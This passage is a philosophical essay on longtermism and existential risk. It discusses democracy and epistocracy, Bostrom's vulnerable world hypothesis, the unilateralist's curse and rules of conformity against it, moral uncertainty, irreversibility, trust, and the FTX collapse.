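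People choosing in this way would want principles that they would be glad earlier generations had followed. They would care a great deal about existential risk, because a catastrophe could kill them or leave them permanently oppressed. They would also know that most voters in a democracy have little reason to study difficult issues or correct their biases, since a single vote rarely decides anything, and that politicians who want to be re-elected prefer benefits that arrive soon. Nobody knows which political system would reduce existential risk most. Porter and Gibbons conclude that people choosing principles of justice have a reason not to require democracy, so that societies can try alternatives such as *epistocracy*, which gives better-informed citizens more power, and *lottocracy*, which selects lawmakers by lot.

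They do not defend dictatorship. They would keep all the other liberties that Rawls requires, and any inequality in political power would have to benefit the people who had less of it. They claim only that existential risk gives us a significant reason against requiring democracy. Other considerations, such as the importance of equal votes for citizens' self-respect, might outweigh that reason.

Cremer and Kemp, by contrast, think that large and diverse groups tend to make better decisions than small groups of experts. One argument for this uses Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a question with two answers, and each has a 51% chance of being right. The majority will then be right about 74% of the time, or about 98% with 10,001 voters. But if each voter has only a 49% chance of being right, the majority of the larger group will be right only about 2% of the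 time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that voters are reliable enough on technical questions about existential risk. Schmidt and Barrett point out that experts may not be much better at predicting the distant future, which would weaken the case for putting them in charge.

Porter and Gibbons's argument rests mainly on a modest premise, that democracy may not *always* minimise existential risk. This is surely true, but it is also true of every other institution. A society that censored dangerous research might also be safer, so the same reasoning gives us a reason not to require freedom of speech. They accept that their argument might extend to other rights. Their case then depends on how strong the reason is, and there is little evidence about that. They are right that the poor record of today's dictatorships doesn't show how a liberal society without equal votes would perform. Such a society might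 do better, but there is not much evidence that it would.

Experiments with the right to vote are also unusually hard to undo. Voters who dislike a new citizens' assembly can abolish it, but people who have given up their votes may be unable to get them back. It is unclear who would then protect their other liberties. Porter and Gibbons count permanent oppression as an existential catastrophe, so anyone choosing principles of justice for their reasons would have to take this danger seriously.

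Even if their argument succeeds, it permits a society to adopt a different system of government for everyone's benefit, but does not permit a small group in an existing democracy to act alone. Lottocracy, perhaps the most attractive alternative, also does not favour people with the correct moral view, since a fair lottery gives every citizen the same chance of being chosen.

### Bostrom's case for extraordinary powers

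In 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction that makes atomic bombs possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anybody could have made one from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Science students would have worked out how, and sooner or later some people would have destroyed cities.

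Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. He hypothesises that the urn contains at least one technology that will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world changes in fundamental ways. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems that require cooperation. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

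Bostrom thinks that if such a technology existed, even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. The argument is strong because it doesn't depend on a minority moral view. Nearly everyone has reason to want protection from neighbours with atomic bombs, whatever they think about future generations.

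Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Cremer and Kemp describe worldwide surveillance as his "preferred solution", which understates how conditional his argument is. Their better point is that an aspiring autocrat could repeat his argument without showing that the dangerous technology exists. They add that little evidence shows that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States, and that the states and companies that would run the system are often the ones developing dangerous technologies.

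The argument for surveillance is easiest to accept after the technology has destroyed a few cities and everyone can see the danger. But Bostrom says that in some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. Citizens would then have to give up their privacy because of a forecast that reasonable people could reject.

Citizens might not even be allowed to hear the evidence. Szilard wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but he could not explain why without spreading the dangerous idea. In Bostrom's imagined version, a government that banned nuclear physics could not tell the public why. Citizens can't accept a justification they aren't allowed to hear, so extraordinary powers could be hardest to justify publicly when the danger provides the best case for them. A government could let elected representatives and judges examine the evidence in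 private, and have the powers expire unless these reviewers renew them. Citizens would still have to take the danger on trust, but they wouldn't have to rely only on the people who want the powers.

Strong longtermists should have further doubts. Bostrom deliberately sets his standard for devastation below an existential catastrophe. Humanity would probably recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, but it might never escape a world government that used total surveillance to stay in power. Someone who cares most about the very long run could therefore refuse a system that prevented several such disasters if it made permanent dictatorship even slightly more likely. People who care mostly about the living might reasonably accept it.

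Bostrom also suggests more limited measures against engineered pathogens. Governments could require background checks in some laboratories and licences for amateur biologists, and could allow only a few closely monitored companies to make DNA to order. These measures would burden some researchers and protect against fewer dangers than worldwide surveillance would. But an elected legislature could debate them in public and repeal them if they didn't work, and people could see their value without accepting longtermism.

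## The unilateralist's curse and the rules proposed against it

Szilard's plan to keep the chain reaction secret required every physicist who understood the reaction to stay silent. Any one of them who thought secrecy did more harm than good could have ended it by publishing a paper. In a *unilateralist situation*, each member of a group can bring about or block an outcome for everybody, whatever the other members think. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, argue that too many harmful initiatives go ahead in such situations, even if everyone cares only about the common good. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*.

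In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Publishing the discovery could help others develop defences against such a virus, but could also help someone build a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread.

The curse is a reason for restraint that does not depend on legitimacy. Even if the saboteurs in the medical case think they need nobody's permission, they should ask whether they favour sabotage only because they have overestimated its value more than any other group that could carry it out.

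### How the curse arises

Bostrom and his co-authors illustrate the problem with a simple model. An initiative has a true value *V\**, which is positive if it would do more good than harm. *N* agents can each carry it out, and none knows *V\**. Each agent's estimate is *V\** plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative and is independent of the other agents' errors. Each agent acts if her estimate is positive.

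Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that *V\** is negative. An agent stays out of it as long as her error is too small to make the harm look like a benefit, which means no larger than −*V\**. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that an error is at most *x*, she stays out with probability *F*(−*V\**). The harm doesn't happen only if all *N* agents stay out, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is *F*(−*V\**) multiplied by itself *N* times. The probability that somebody acts is therefore

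1 − *F*(−*V\**)^*N*.

The paper assumes that errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so one unit of value is the size of a typical error. For an initiative with a true value of −1, *F*(1) is about 0.841, and the formula gives these results:

| Agents able to act | Probability that someone carries out the harmful initiative |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | 29.2% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
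| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

Each agent in the last row is as careful as the single agent in the first. As the group grows, the probability that at least one agent acts approaches certainty, unless agents' errors are limited in size and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error wouldn't make it look worthwhile.

The curse is weaker when the harm is large compared with a typical error. With five agents, an initiative worth −2 goes ahead about 11% of the time, and one worth −3 less than 1% of the time. The curse can still matter for extinction risks, even though extinction would be so bad, because people's estimates of those risks also vary enormously. Two careful groups could easily disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much the medical technology raises the probability of extinction.

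The unilateralist's curse resembles what economists call the *winner's curse*. When several companies bid for an oil field, the highest bidder has probably overestimated how much oil there is. The unilateralist's curse differs in that the agents want what is best for everyone rather than for themselves. It is also roughly the reverse of Condorcet's jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to get further from it, and in a unilateralist situation the highest estimate determines what happens.

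In one real example, Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin badly underestimated the harm, but he mainly wanted some hunting and a reminder of home, so he probably wasn't trying to serve the common good.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a better example. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium atoms could produce an explosive chain reaction, and he decided to tell no one. He assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments, and some of them may have kept quiet for the same reason. When war broke out, he began to fear a German atomic bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and his co-authors, set off the British bomb project. They think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong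 to speak, but Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat that led him to do so.

### Blocking an outcome

The same problem arises when any one agent can block something. If an initiative worth +1 needs the cooperation of five people, the most pessimistic of them decides, and the probability that someone wrongly blocks it is again 57.8%. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are in this position, since each can veto a resolution. Some vetoes protect a country's own interests, but others may come from a different view of the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would obstruct peace talks.

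The curse therefore biases the result towards whichever outcome one agent can produce alone, whether cautious or bold. Suppose that releasing the medical technology would be best, but any of five groups could sabotage it. The most worried group then decides the outcome, which makes sabotage too likely. If instead withholding the technology would be best, and five researchers each know how to make it, release becomes too likely because withholding it requires all five to keep quiet.

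Longtermists who fear the spread of dangerous discoveries have good reason to take the curse seriously, and the same reasoning counts against anyone who would sabotage other people's work to protect the future. The curse doesn't apply to inventors who decide as one body and are the only people able to release the technology; they may be mistaken, but not because they are the most pessimistic of several groups.

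### Sharing information and discounting one's own optimism

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a *principle of conformity*. Under this principle, someone who acts for the common good in a unilateralist situation should become less likely to undertake or block an initiative alone. The reduction should be just large enough that the curse would be expected to disappear if everyone in that situation did the same. They describe several ways to follow the principle.

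The most obvious remedy is for the agents to talk to each other. If the five agents in the model shared their estimates and acted on the average, their errors would partly cancel out, and they would carry out an initiative worth −1 only 1.3% of the time. But the agents may not know who else is in a position to act, and sharing information can be the dangerous step, as in the HIV case. People also often go on disagreeing after hearing the same evidence and arguments. Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same beliefs and all know one another's conclusions, but few real groups come close to meeting those conditions.

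An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has decided against acting. So even if she can't consult the others, she should estimate the initiative's value on the assumption that she is the most optimistic person in the group. Sensible bidders in an auction reason the same way when they bid less than they think an item is worth.

To calculate how cautious an agent should be, Bostrom and his co-authors assume that the values of possible initiatives follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that all the agents know this and use the same threshold. A single agent should act whenever her estimate is positive. If there are two agents, each should act only if her estimate is above 0.54, and if there are four, only if it is above 1. When one of two agents has an estimate of 0.54, the assumption that the other agent's estimate is lower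 cancels out the evidence of her own, so she should expect the initiative to be worth nothing.

With four agents, this rule lowers the probability that someone carries out an initiative worth −1 from 49.9% to 8.8%. But the agents also fail to carry out an initiative worth +1 about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% if they all trust their own estimates.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses this kind of reasoning to show that the curse depends on the altruists being naive, although people often describe it as affecting any group of altruists who act separately. The essay returns to the scientists with the dangerous discovery and supposes that each has a favourable or unfavourable impression of publishing. If a scientist with a favourable impression considers the only case in which her choice matters, she will conclude that all her colleagues formed unfavourable ones and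 that she should keep quiet.

But if everyone reasons like this, nobody will publish, whatever their impression, so she can't infer anything from the others' silence. She should then trust her own impression, which returns her to the original problem. Scientists can avoid this circularity by each acting on a favourable impression only some of the time. Suppose there are fifteen scientists, each impression is right 75% of the time, and publishing a harmful discovery is as bad as withholding a useful one. If publishing is harmful, at least one naive scientist will publish 98.7% of the time. Rational scientists publish about 15% of the time when their impression is favourable, which reduces the probability of harmful publication to about 43%. They also fail to publish a useful discovery about 18% of the time.

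That is still a poor record, since a majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The essay also isn't really an objection to the principle of conformity. A reader replied that drawing conclusions from other people's silence is one way of following the principle, and Bostrom and his co-authors recommend doing so to agents who are rational enough, though they doubt that many people are. The essay cites some evidence that people do better than one might expect, including a study of federal auctions in which companies largely avoided the winner's curse. But companies bid repeatedly and lose money when they get it wrong, whereas a group considering whether to sabotage a medical technology will probably face that decision only once.

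### Deferring in action

People who can't reach agreement by talking, or can't do the calculations, can keep their own opinions but let the group decide what they do. Bostrom and his co-authors call this *moral deference* and summarize it as "comply in action, defy in thought". Almost any rule that takes the decision away from the most optimistic agent would remove the curse. For example, the group could agree that only its tallest member may act. Because height is unrelated to optimism, she would be no more likely than anyone else to overestimate the initiative's value. But the group would have no protection if she were wrong, and few people would accept such a rule.

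The more practical rules proposed against the curse rely on existing institutions, a vote or an imagined vote. An agent could defer to laws and customs that already prevent people from acting alone. After two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that would be easy to misuse. The agreement had no legal force, but it made it harder for one enthusiastic editor to decide for everybody. Deferring to national law doesn't help when a decision affects the whole world. If one country allows a technology that the others ban, the most optimistic government decides for everyone, just as the most optimistic scientist would have.

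Where no suitable institution exists, the people able to act can create a procedure. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss whether it was safe. The moratorium held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced widely accepted guidelines for resuming the work. The scientists reached these decisions by consensus. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that groups could also hold a majority vote and abide by the result.

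If a vote is impossible, an agent can imagine one and act only if she thinks most of the others would agree. This works as well as a real vote if she knows what the others think. In practice it works less well because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, but it should still restrain an agent who knows that she is unusually optimistic.

The following table compares the rules for five agents, using the paper's assumptions. Under the stricter threshold, each agent acts only if her estimate is above about 1.13.

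| Rule | A harmful initiative (−1) goes ahead | A good initiative (+1) does not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trusts her own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% |
| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Everyone uses the stricter threshold | about 8% | about 5% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Act on the average estimate | 1.3% | 1.3% |

A vote does almost as well as sharing all the estimates, and it only requires people to say yes or no.

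One can defer without accepting any particular moral theory. A rule consequentialist, who thinks right acts are those that the best set of rules would allow, could regard deference as one of those rules. Others could treat it as a way to avoid mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) compare it with Joseph Raz's account of authority, on which people should normally obey someone if doing so would help them act on the reasons they already have. A saboteur's own aim of saving as many lives as possible therefore gives her a reason to defer. If she is likely to be wrong when she disagrees with everyone else, acting alone will tend to lead to more deaths.

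People who go along with a group's decisions for long may find it difficult to keep disagreeing privately. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (2026) describes how members of a group see questioning as ordinary diligence when it is common, but as opposition when it becomes rare. They then stop cooperating with the person who asked, so fewer members bother to form their own judgement. Such a group could learn very little from a vote. The rule against acting alone needs to leave people free to argue, and members need to see that they won't be penalised for it.

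### When everyone able to act shares a moral view

In the model, people disagree because they have made different mistakes about the same thing, which Bostrom and his co-authors call the common good. It depends partly on everyone's well-being, but it may also depend on how well-being is distributed or on things that are valuable in themselves. The agents don't have to agree on a complete moral theory, but the calculations require that there is one true value for everyone to estimate and that the agents' errors are independent.

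A shared moral view can undermine the second requirement. Suppose again that an initiative has a true value of −1 and that any one of five people can carry it out. All five share a mistaken moral premise that adds 1 to each of their estimates. Their estimates then centre on 0 instead of −1, and each person has a 50% chance of favouring the initiative. If each trusts her own estimate, the probability that at least one of them acts is 96.9%.

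A majority vote now errs 50% of the time, as does acting on the average estimate, and the stricter threshold does no better. These rules work by cancelling errors that differ from person to person, so they can't cancel one that everybody makes. If the premise adds two units, a majority wrongly approves the initiative 96.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% if the tallest member decides alone. Voting makes the mistake more likely in this case because it cancels the individual errors in the other direction that would sometimes have prevented it.

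In the medical case the effect would be far stronger, because counting 10¹⁶ future people turns a net loss of 92,000 expected lives into a gain of about ten billion. Five groups of saboteurs who all counted future people could have estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of ten thousand and still all vote for sabotage. Their agreement would reflect a shared moral premise and would not be evidence that the premise was true.

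*Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* applies the curse to people who share the contested moral concern that some AI systems might be capable of suffering. Its example is ten organisations that want to prevent mistreatment of such systems, each of which is right 90% of the time about whether a given measure would help. If each acts on its own judgement, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will adopt a given harmful measure. They could reduce this risk by consulting one another, since they have the same goal and differ only about how to achieve it. But this would do little to show whether the goal deserves the priority they give it.

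The illustration assumes that the shared premise is false. If the premise is true, the people who reject it share the mistake. Suppose that future people do count, and that an initiative is worth +1 given that they do but would be worth −1 if they didn't. Five people who accept that future people count would wrongly reject the initiative in a vote 3.1% of the time, compared with 96.9% for five people who deny it. So we can't determine from the model alone whether longtermists should defer to everyone else or everyone else should defer to longtermists. The model does show that a longtermist who has checked her plan only with other longtermists has left the most controversial part of her reasoning unchecked.

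People with different values may also not be estimating the same quantity. A reader of *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay that defends acting alone, argues that the curse then no longer applies, because nothing implies that unilateral action will happen more often than it should. That is right about the calculations, but it does little to reassure people who oppose the action. If twenty groups with different values can each sabotage the technology, the group whose values most favour sabotage will decide for all of them, however unusual those values are.

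Differences in values also make the rules harder to maintain. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that when identical agents all follow the best strategy they can share, none of them could improve the expected result by departing from it alone. His proof assumes that they all judge outcomes in the same way. An agent who gives future people a thousand times more weight than the others do may well expect a better result, by her own standards, from ignoring the agreed strategy.

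### Who should have a vote

Bostrom and his co-authors first describe a vote among the people able to carry out the initiative, then ask whether more people should take part. Suppose two of the three people who could act are in favour, but millions of others will feel the effects and almost all of them think the initiative is harmful. They suggest it might seem morally better to let all of those people vote.

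A vote among only the people able to act would also be biased from the start, since some people never developed the ability because they thought the initiative was a bad idea. Someone who considers it wrong to destroy other people's work, for example, is unlikely to learn how to get into a secure laboratory, so the people able to sabotage one will tend to be those who already approve of sabotage.

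Widening the vote can correct a shared mistake as long as the new voters don't also make it. In the first illustration, five people with a mistaken premise approved a harmful initiative 50% of the time. If ten people without that premise join them, a majority of the fifteen approves it only about 2% of the time. The newcomers reduce the error even if they are no better at judging the facts, because their estimates are not all too high for the same reason.

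A vote's accuracy depends on how independent the voters are, and a headcount can be misleading about that. Another reader of the essay imagines that 90% of a population belongs to one religion and takes its opinion on some question from the same guru. Their agreement is little better as evidence than the guru's opinion alone. If the other 10% follow many different teachers and all reject the guru's answer, their agreement may be better evidence. Minorities therefore have some reason to trust a conclusion their members reached separately, but this gives little support to longtermists who learned the argument from the same few books.

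Outsiders may also lack the information they need to judge. In the HIV case, nobody can ask the public whether to reveal the discovery without revealing it. The scientists could instead imagine how people would vote if they knew what the scientists know. This is better than not considering other people at all, but the scientists still decide what everyone else would think, and they may imagine a public that agrees with them.

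Bostrom and his co-authors also give a reason to deny a say to some people who are able to act. Suppose five countries could each start a project to cool the planet. Four agree to abide by a vote, while the fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Letting the fifth country vote seems unfair, because it would influence the others without giving up anything. The same applies to saboteurs who consult other groups but intend to destroy the technology regardless of the answer.

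They leave open who should vote, but note that the narrower group is often easy to identify. That is an advantage when there is little time, but it matters less when the agents all share an unusual moral view, because a vote among them is then least useful. At Asilomar, for example, a meeting of scientists was well suited to finding out whether recombinant DNA was dangerous and how to contain it, but less suited to deciding how much danger the public should accept for the sake of the research. A wider vote would have been better for that.

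### Acting alone in history

"The Unilateralist's Curse", which proposes the principle of conformity, also raises the most awkward objection to it, which is that following the principle might not have made history go better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents who did things that most of their contemporaries opposed. The 2013 version of the paper admits that the principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth goes round the Sun, and it calls this implication embarrassing.

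The published paper's main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that showed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would not have leaked the documents.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission. It adds Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman to the list of people who did good by acting alone. It argues that society already discourages such people heavily, through prison, lawsuits, lost promotions and the disapproval of their friends, and that improving on existing practice is hard anyway. A general principle of conformity would add to these obstacles. The essay claims that in the few areas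 that call for special caution, such as weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. It concludes that anyone who wants to stop an initiative should argue about the specific harm it would do.

The people on the list support the saboteurs' case less than they first seem to. Galileo, most of the British abolitionists, and Semmelweis, the doctor who wanted his colleagues to wash their hands, relied on persuasion. Schindler and Tubman helped people who wanted their help, and those who tried to stop them were hardly making an honest estimate of the common good. Petrov was a Soviet officer whose job was to assess missile warnings, and in 1983 he judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

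Ellsberg comes closer to the saboteurs, because he did something irreversible that his colleagues opposed. But he gave the public information and let them decide what to do about the war, whereas the saboteurs would secretly take a decision away from everyone else. The people who kept the secret were also not impartial, since many worked for the government whose conduct the papers revealed.

The essay is also right that arguments about specific harms are usually more useful than a general warning. If the saboteurs think the technology could help someone build a pathogen, a biologist who shows them why it couldn't will do more good than a philosopher who tells them to conform. But the curse arises when people have already considered the specific harms and one of them has got the answer wrong. That person is the least likely to distrust her own arguments. The essay gives no evidence that altruists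 matter little where technology is most dangerous, and Rotblat's decision suggests that they sometimes matter a great deal.

### The authors' reply

One of several answers Bostrom and his co-authors give to the objection from history is that people who acted alone, like moral minorities, may be easier to remember when they turned out to be right. This is plausible, but Bostrom and his co-authors have not counted the forgotten failures, so it is a reason to distrust the historical record, not to think that the record favours conformity.

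They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included people without access to the documents. Many of them might have supported the leak. This gives the right result for Ellsberg but makes the principle less definite. Someone who can choose the electorate after deciding what she wants to do can usually find one that agrees with her. The principle works better if agents decide who counts on general grounds, such as who will bear the consequences, before they ask how those people would vote.

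Their most important answer is that the curse could be real and still have done good. If most people in the past were far too deferential to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have offset some of that deference, and removing only one of two opposing biases can make the result worse. They therefore say that the principle applies most clearly where the bias towards unilateral action is stronger than the pressure to conform. They think science may have become such an area since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes and reputations for being original and first.

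On this answer the curse still exists, but much of the critics' objection stands. To know whether the principle would help in a particular field, we would have to know how strong the pressure to conform is there, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it. The pressure also varies within a field. A young researcher may be afraid to criticise a famous colleague but also be under great pressure to publish a risky result before her rivals do. It would make sense to encourage her to speak up more and to publish less hastily.

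The 2013 version includes an answer that the published paper omits, that unilateralists may have been lucky. It notes that their luck could have lasted for centuries because many separate acts of defiance may have amounted to a single bet on science and innovation. Even a bad bet could have turned out well. The historical record doesn't show whether this one was bad, so the answer is a weak defence of the principle. It does explain why past success is poor evidence about initiatives that could cause extinction, since we would not be here to look back if one had done so.

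Another worry about the same version is that conformity makes powerful groups better at working together. The bosses of a criminal cartel may sincerely believe that it serves the common good. If each of them follows the principle and refuses to break ranks, the cartel will last longer and everyone else will be worse off. A small group with an unusual moral view could benefit in the same way. Five groups of saboteurs that agreed to act only by majority vote would make fewer impulsive mistakes, but would also be more disciplined when they did act against the patients.

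### Where existing institutions already help

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument and asks where it matters in practice. He thinks existing institutions often deal with the curse already, even if they arose for other reasons. For example, a single city could probably afford to start cooling the planet with sulphate particles. But a city seems very unlikely to do this against the objections of the rest of the world, because countries are used to settling such matters through long negotiations, in which they also learn what the others think.

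Individuals can do good by ignoring the curse when someone else will catch their mistakes. Armstrong imagines a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Other researchers are looking at similar molecules, so she might worry that she is just the most optimistic of them. She should still pass the molecule on, because drug development has many later stages meant to find such problems. Likewise, most new companies fail, but an economy benefits when founders try ideas that others think are worthless.

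He thinks the curse matters most in areas where society has no such protection:

- Small probabilities of extreme harm. Scientists who make flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them have relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary research, often by colleagues with similar priorities.
- Activities that governments regulate badly or not at all. Governments in the 1920s had no effective way to control pollution, so nobody stopped companies from adding lead to petrol.
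- New technologies, particularly those that a large company could give to so many people that governments would find it hard to withdraw them.

The medical technology belongs in the first and third groups. Regulators test whether a treatment harms the patients who take it, and a one-in-a-million increase in the risk of extinction would not appear in any clinical trial. This is a strong reason for the inventors to consult people outside their own team before they release the technology. The saboteurs might also cite this gap to argue that somebody has to act because no institution will. But a drug company that misjudges a risk may at least hear from a regulator, whereas nobody reviews a secret plan to destroy a laboratory, so nothing will stop the saboteurs if they have misjudged the risk.

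## Caution before overriding other people's preferences

Nobody else will review the saboteurs' plan, so only they can check it. Suppose they are sure that future people count, think that stakes this high override every constraint, and are the only group able to act, so the unilateralist's curse doesn't arise. They still have reasons to hold back. They may misjudge their own case or have the wrong moral theory, they can't undo what they do, and they will lose other people's trust.

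### Rules for people who misjudge their own case

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, discusses the familiar story of revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are better than a corrupt ruler, replace him, and become corrupt themselves without planning to. He suggests that humans evolved to feel they are acting for the good of the tribe when their behaviour will mainly benefit themselves. If we run on such "corrupted hardware", the feeling that everyone would be better off with us in charge is poor evidence that it is true.

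He therefore favours rules that forbid the tempting behaviour outright, such as "do not cheat to seize power, even for the good of the tribe". A rule that forbade seizing power only when the benefit was illusory would stop nobody, since everyone who breaks it thinks the benefit is real.

Such a rule can help when people are biased towards seeing exceptions to it. To use invented numbers, suppose that breaking the rule would benefit everyone on 10 occasions out of 1,000. Someone recognises 9 of those 10, but her bias also makes her see an exception in a fifth of the other 990, or 198. When she feels sure she has found an exception, she is right only about 4% of the time.

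She makes 22 mistakes for every exception she gets right, so she should keep the rule unless a real exception does more than 22 times as much good as a mistake does harm. This means the rule may not restrain longtermists. If 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, sabotage gains ten billion expected lives when the saboteurs are right and loses 100,000 when they are wrong. On those figures, they should ignore the rule even though they are usually mistaken. To defend the rule, a longtermist has to argue that mistakes also endanger the far future, perhaps because they start conflicts or discredit everyone who works on preventing catastrophes. That is plausible, but it makes the rule depend on another uncertain estimate.

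Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher asking someone who accepts such a rule whether to push a bystander in front of a train to save five people. That person could reply that no human can be as certain of the facts as the story requires. He thinks this reply is a dodge, since people can face terrible choices, and having any legal system means accepting that some innocent people will be jailed. He still keeps the rule for humans and describes it as "just consequentialist reasoning at one meta-level up".

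On his account, the rule does not apply to minds that lack the bias. He thought a well-designed AI could be such a mind, which assumes that its builders can avoid passing the bias on. Creatures that instead exaggerated the harm their selfish acts did to others would need the opposite rule, or they might be afraid to breathe other people's oxygen.

For humans, the rule matters most when the person making the exception gains power or money from it, and less when she bears the losses herself and someone with no stake in the result has checked her reasoning. But altruists can also gain from making exceptions. *Managing risks while trying to do good* points out that people often award status for trying to do good before anyone knows the consequences, so the saboteurs might enjoy being credited with saving the world even if they earned no money.

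### Doubt about one's moral theory

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reason to decide how to help others. Nielsen notes that under its usual definitions, people should do as much good as possible, and that many of its members back away from this. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the foundation Open Philanthropy, defended their reluctance in his 2022 essay *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*. Someone who maximises one thing will sacrifice anything that conflicts with it. That is reasonable only if they are very sure they have chosen the right thing, and effective altruists can't agree on what "good" is, let alone measure it.

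This is a reason not to follow a single theory to an extreme that other serious theories condemn. However, someone who multiplies the value at stake under a theory by the probability that the theory is true can still reach that extreme while doubting the theory. If the saboteurs thought there was only a 1% chance that future people count, they could still credit sabotage with a hundred million expected lives, a thousand times what the patients lose. This calculation assumes that theories measure value in the same units, and Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, notes that it is unclear how to compare the size of a gain on one theory with the size of a loss on another.

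A person could instead give each theory she takes seriously some influence, but none complete control. She might then give generously to pandemic defences because longtermism may be true, but refuse to sabotage a cure because longtermism may be false. This reason for restraint no longer applies when the theories agree, as they mostly do about cheap protection against pandemics. By the same reasoning, a critic of longtermism who is fairly sure that only living people matter should still do a little for later generations in case she is wrong.

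### Steps that nobody can undo

Suppose a measure has a 60% chance of doing ten units of good and a 40% chance of doing ten units of harm. Acting now is worth two units on average. If waiting a year would reveal whether the measure is harmful but reduce any benefit by one unit, waiting is worth 5.4 units. But if we could act now and cancel a harmful measure with a total loss of one unit, acting now would be worth 5.6. So we should wait if the measure is irreversible and act now if we can reverse it, even though the chance of success is the same in both cases.

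There is no longer a reason to wait when we would learn nothing from the delay or lose too much by it. In this example, waiting stops being worthwhile once it removes more than about two-thirds of the benefit. In an emergency, waiting may remove the whole benefit.

In the medical case, inventors who keep quiet this year can still release the technology next year, but they can't take the knowledge back once they release it. This is a reason for a short delay while experts examine the danger, but a weaker one than it seems, because patients who die during the delay will not benefit from the findings. The saboteurs could similarly argue that the other team can rebuild its laboratory, but many patients will die before it does.

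Extinction is irreversible, and longtermists often think this favours their position. It does when the alternative is a loss that society can later recover from, but much less so when they propose permanent institutions or a permanent ban, since those could also be mistakes that nobody can correct.

### What secret plans do to trust

A biologist who learns that a safety group destroyed another team's laboratory will hesitate to tell any safety group about her own work. The sabotage therefore damages trust in everyone with similar aims, including people who would never have approved it. This is part of why Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to a limit on what they ask of others.

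Concern for trust counts against lying, breaking agreements and secretly interfering with other people's work. It doesn't count against a surprise inspection that a laboratory agreed to in advance, or an unpopular measure that an authorised body adopts openly. It applies even to people who expect to keep their secret, because the expected damage can be large when discovery is unlikely. If exposure would do twenty times as much harm as the act does good, a 5% chance of exposure cancels the benefit.

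### The collapse of FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised to give most of his wealth to charity and funded work on existential risk. In November 2022 its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and about $8 billion was missing. At Bankman-Fried's trial the following year, his co-founder Gary Wang testified that he had changed the exchange's code on Bankman-Fried's instructions so that Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, could withdraw more than it had deposited. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that it had used customers' money to repay its lenders. Customers' money also went into investments, property and political donations.

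Bankman-Fried testified that he had made mistakes but had not defrauded anyone. The jury convicted him of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

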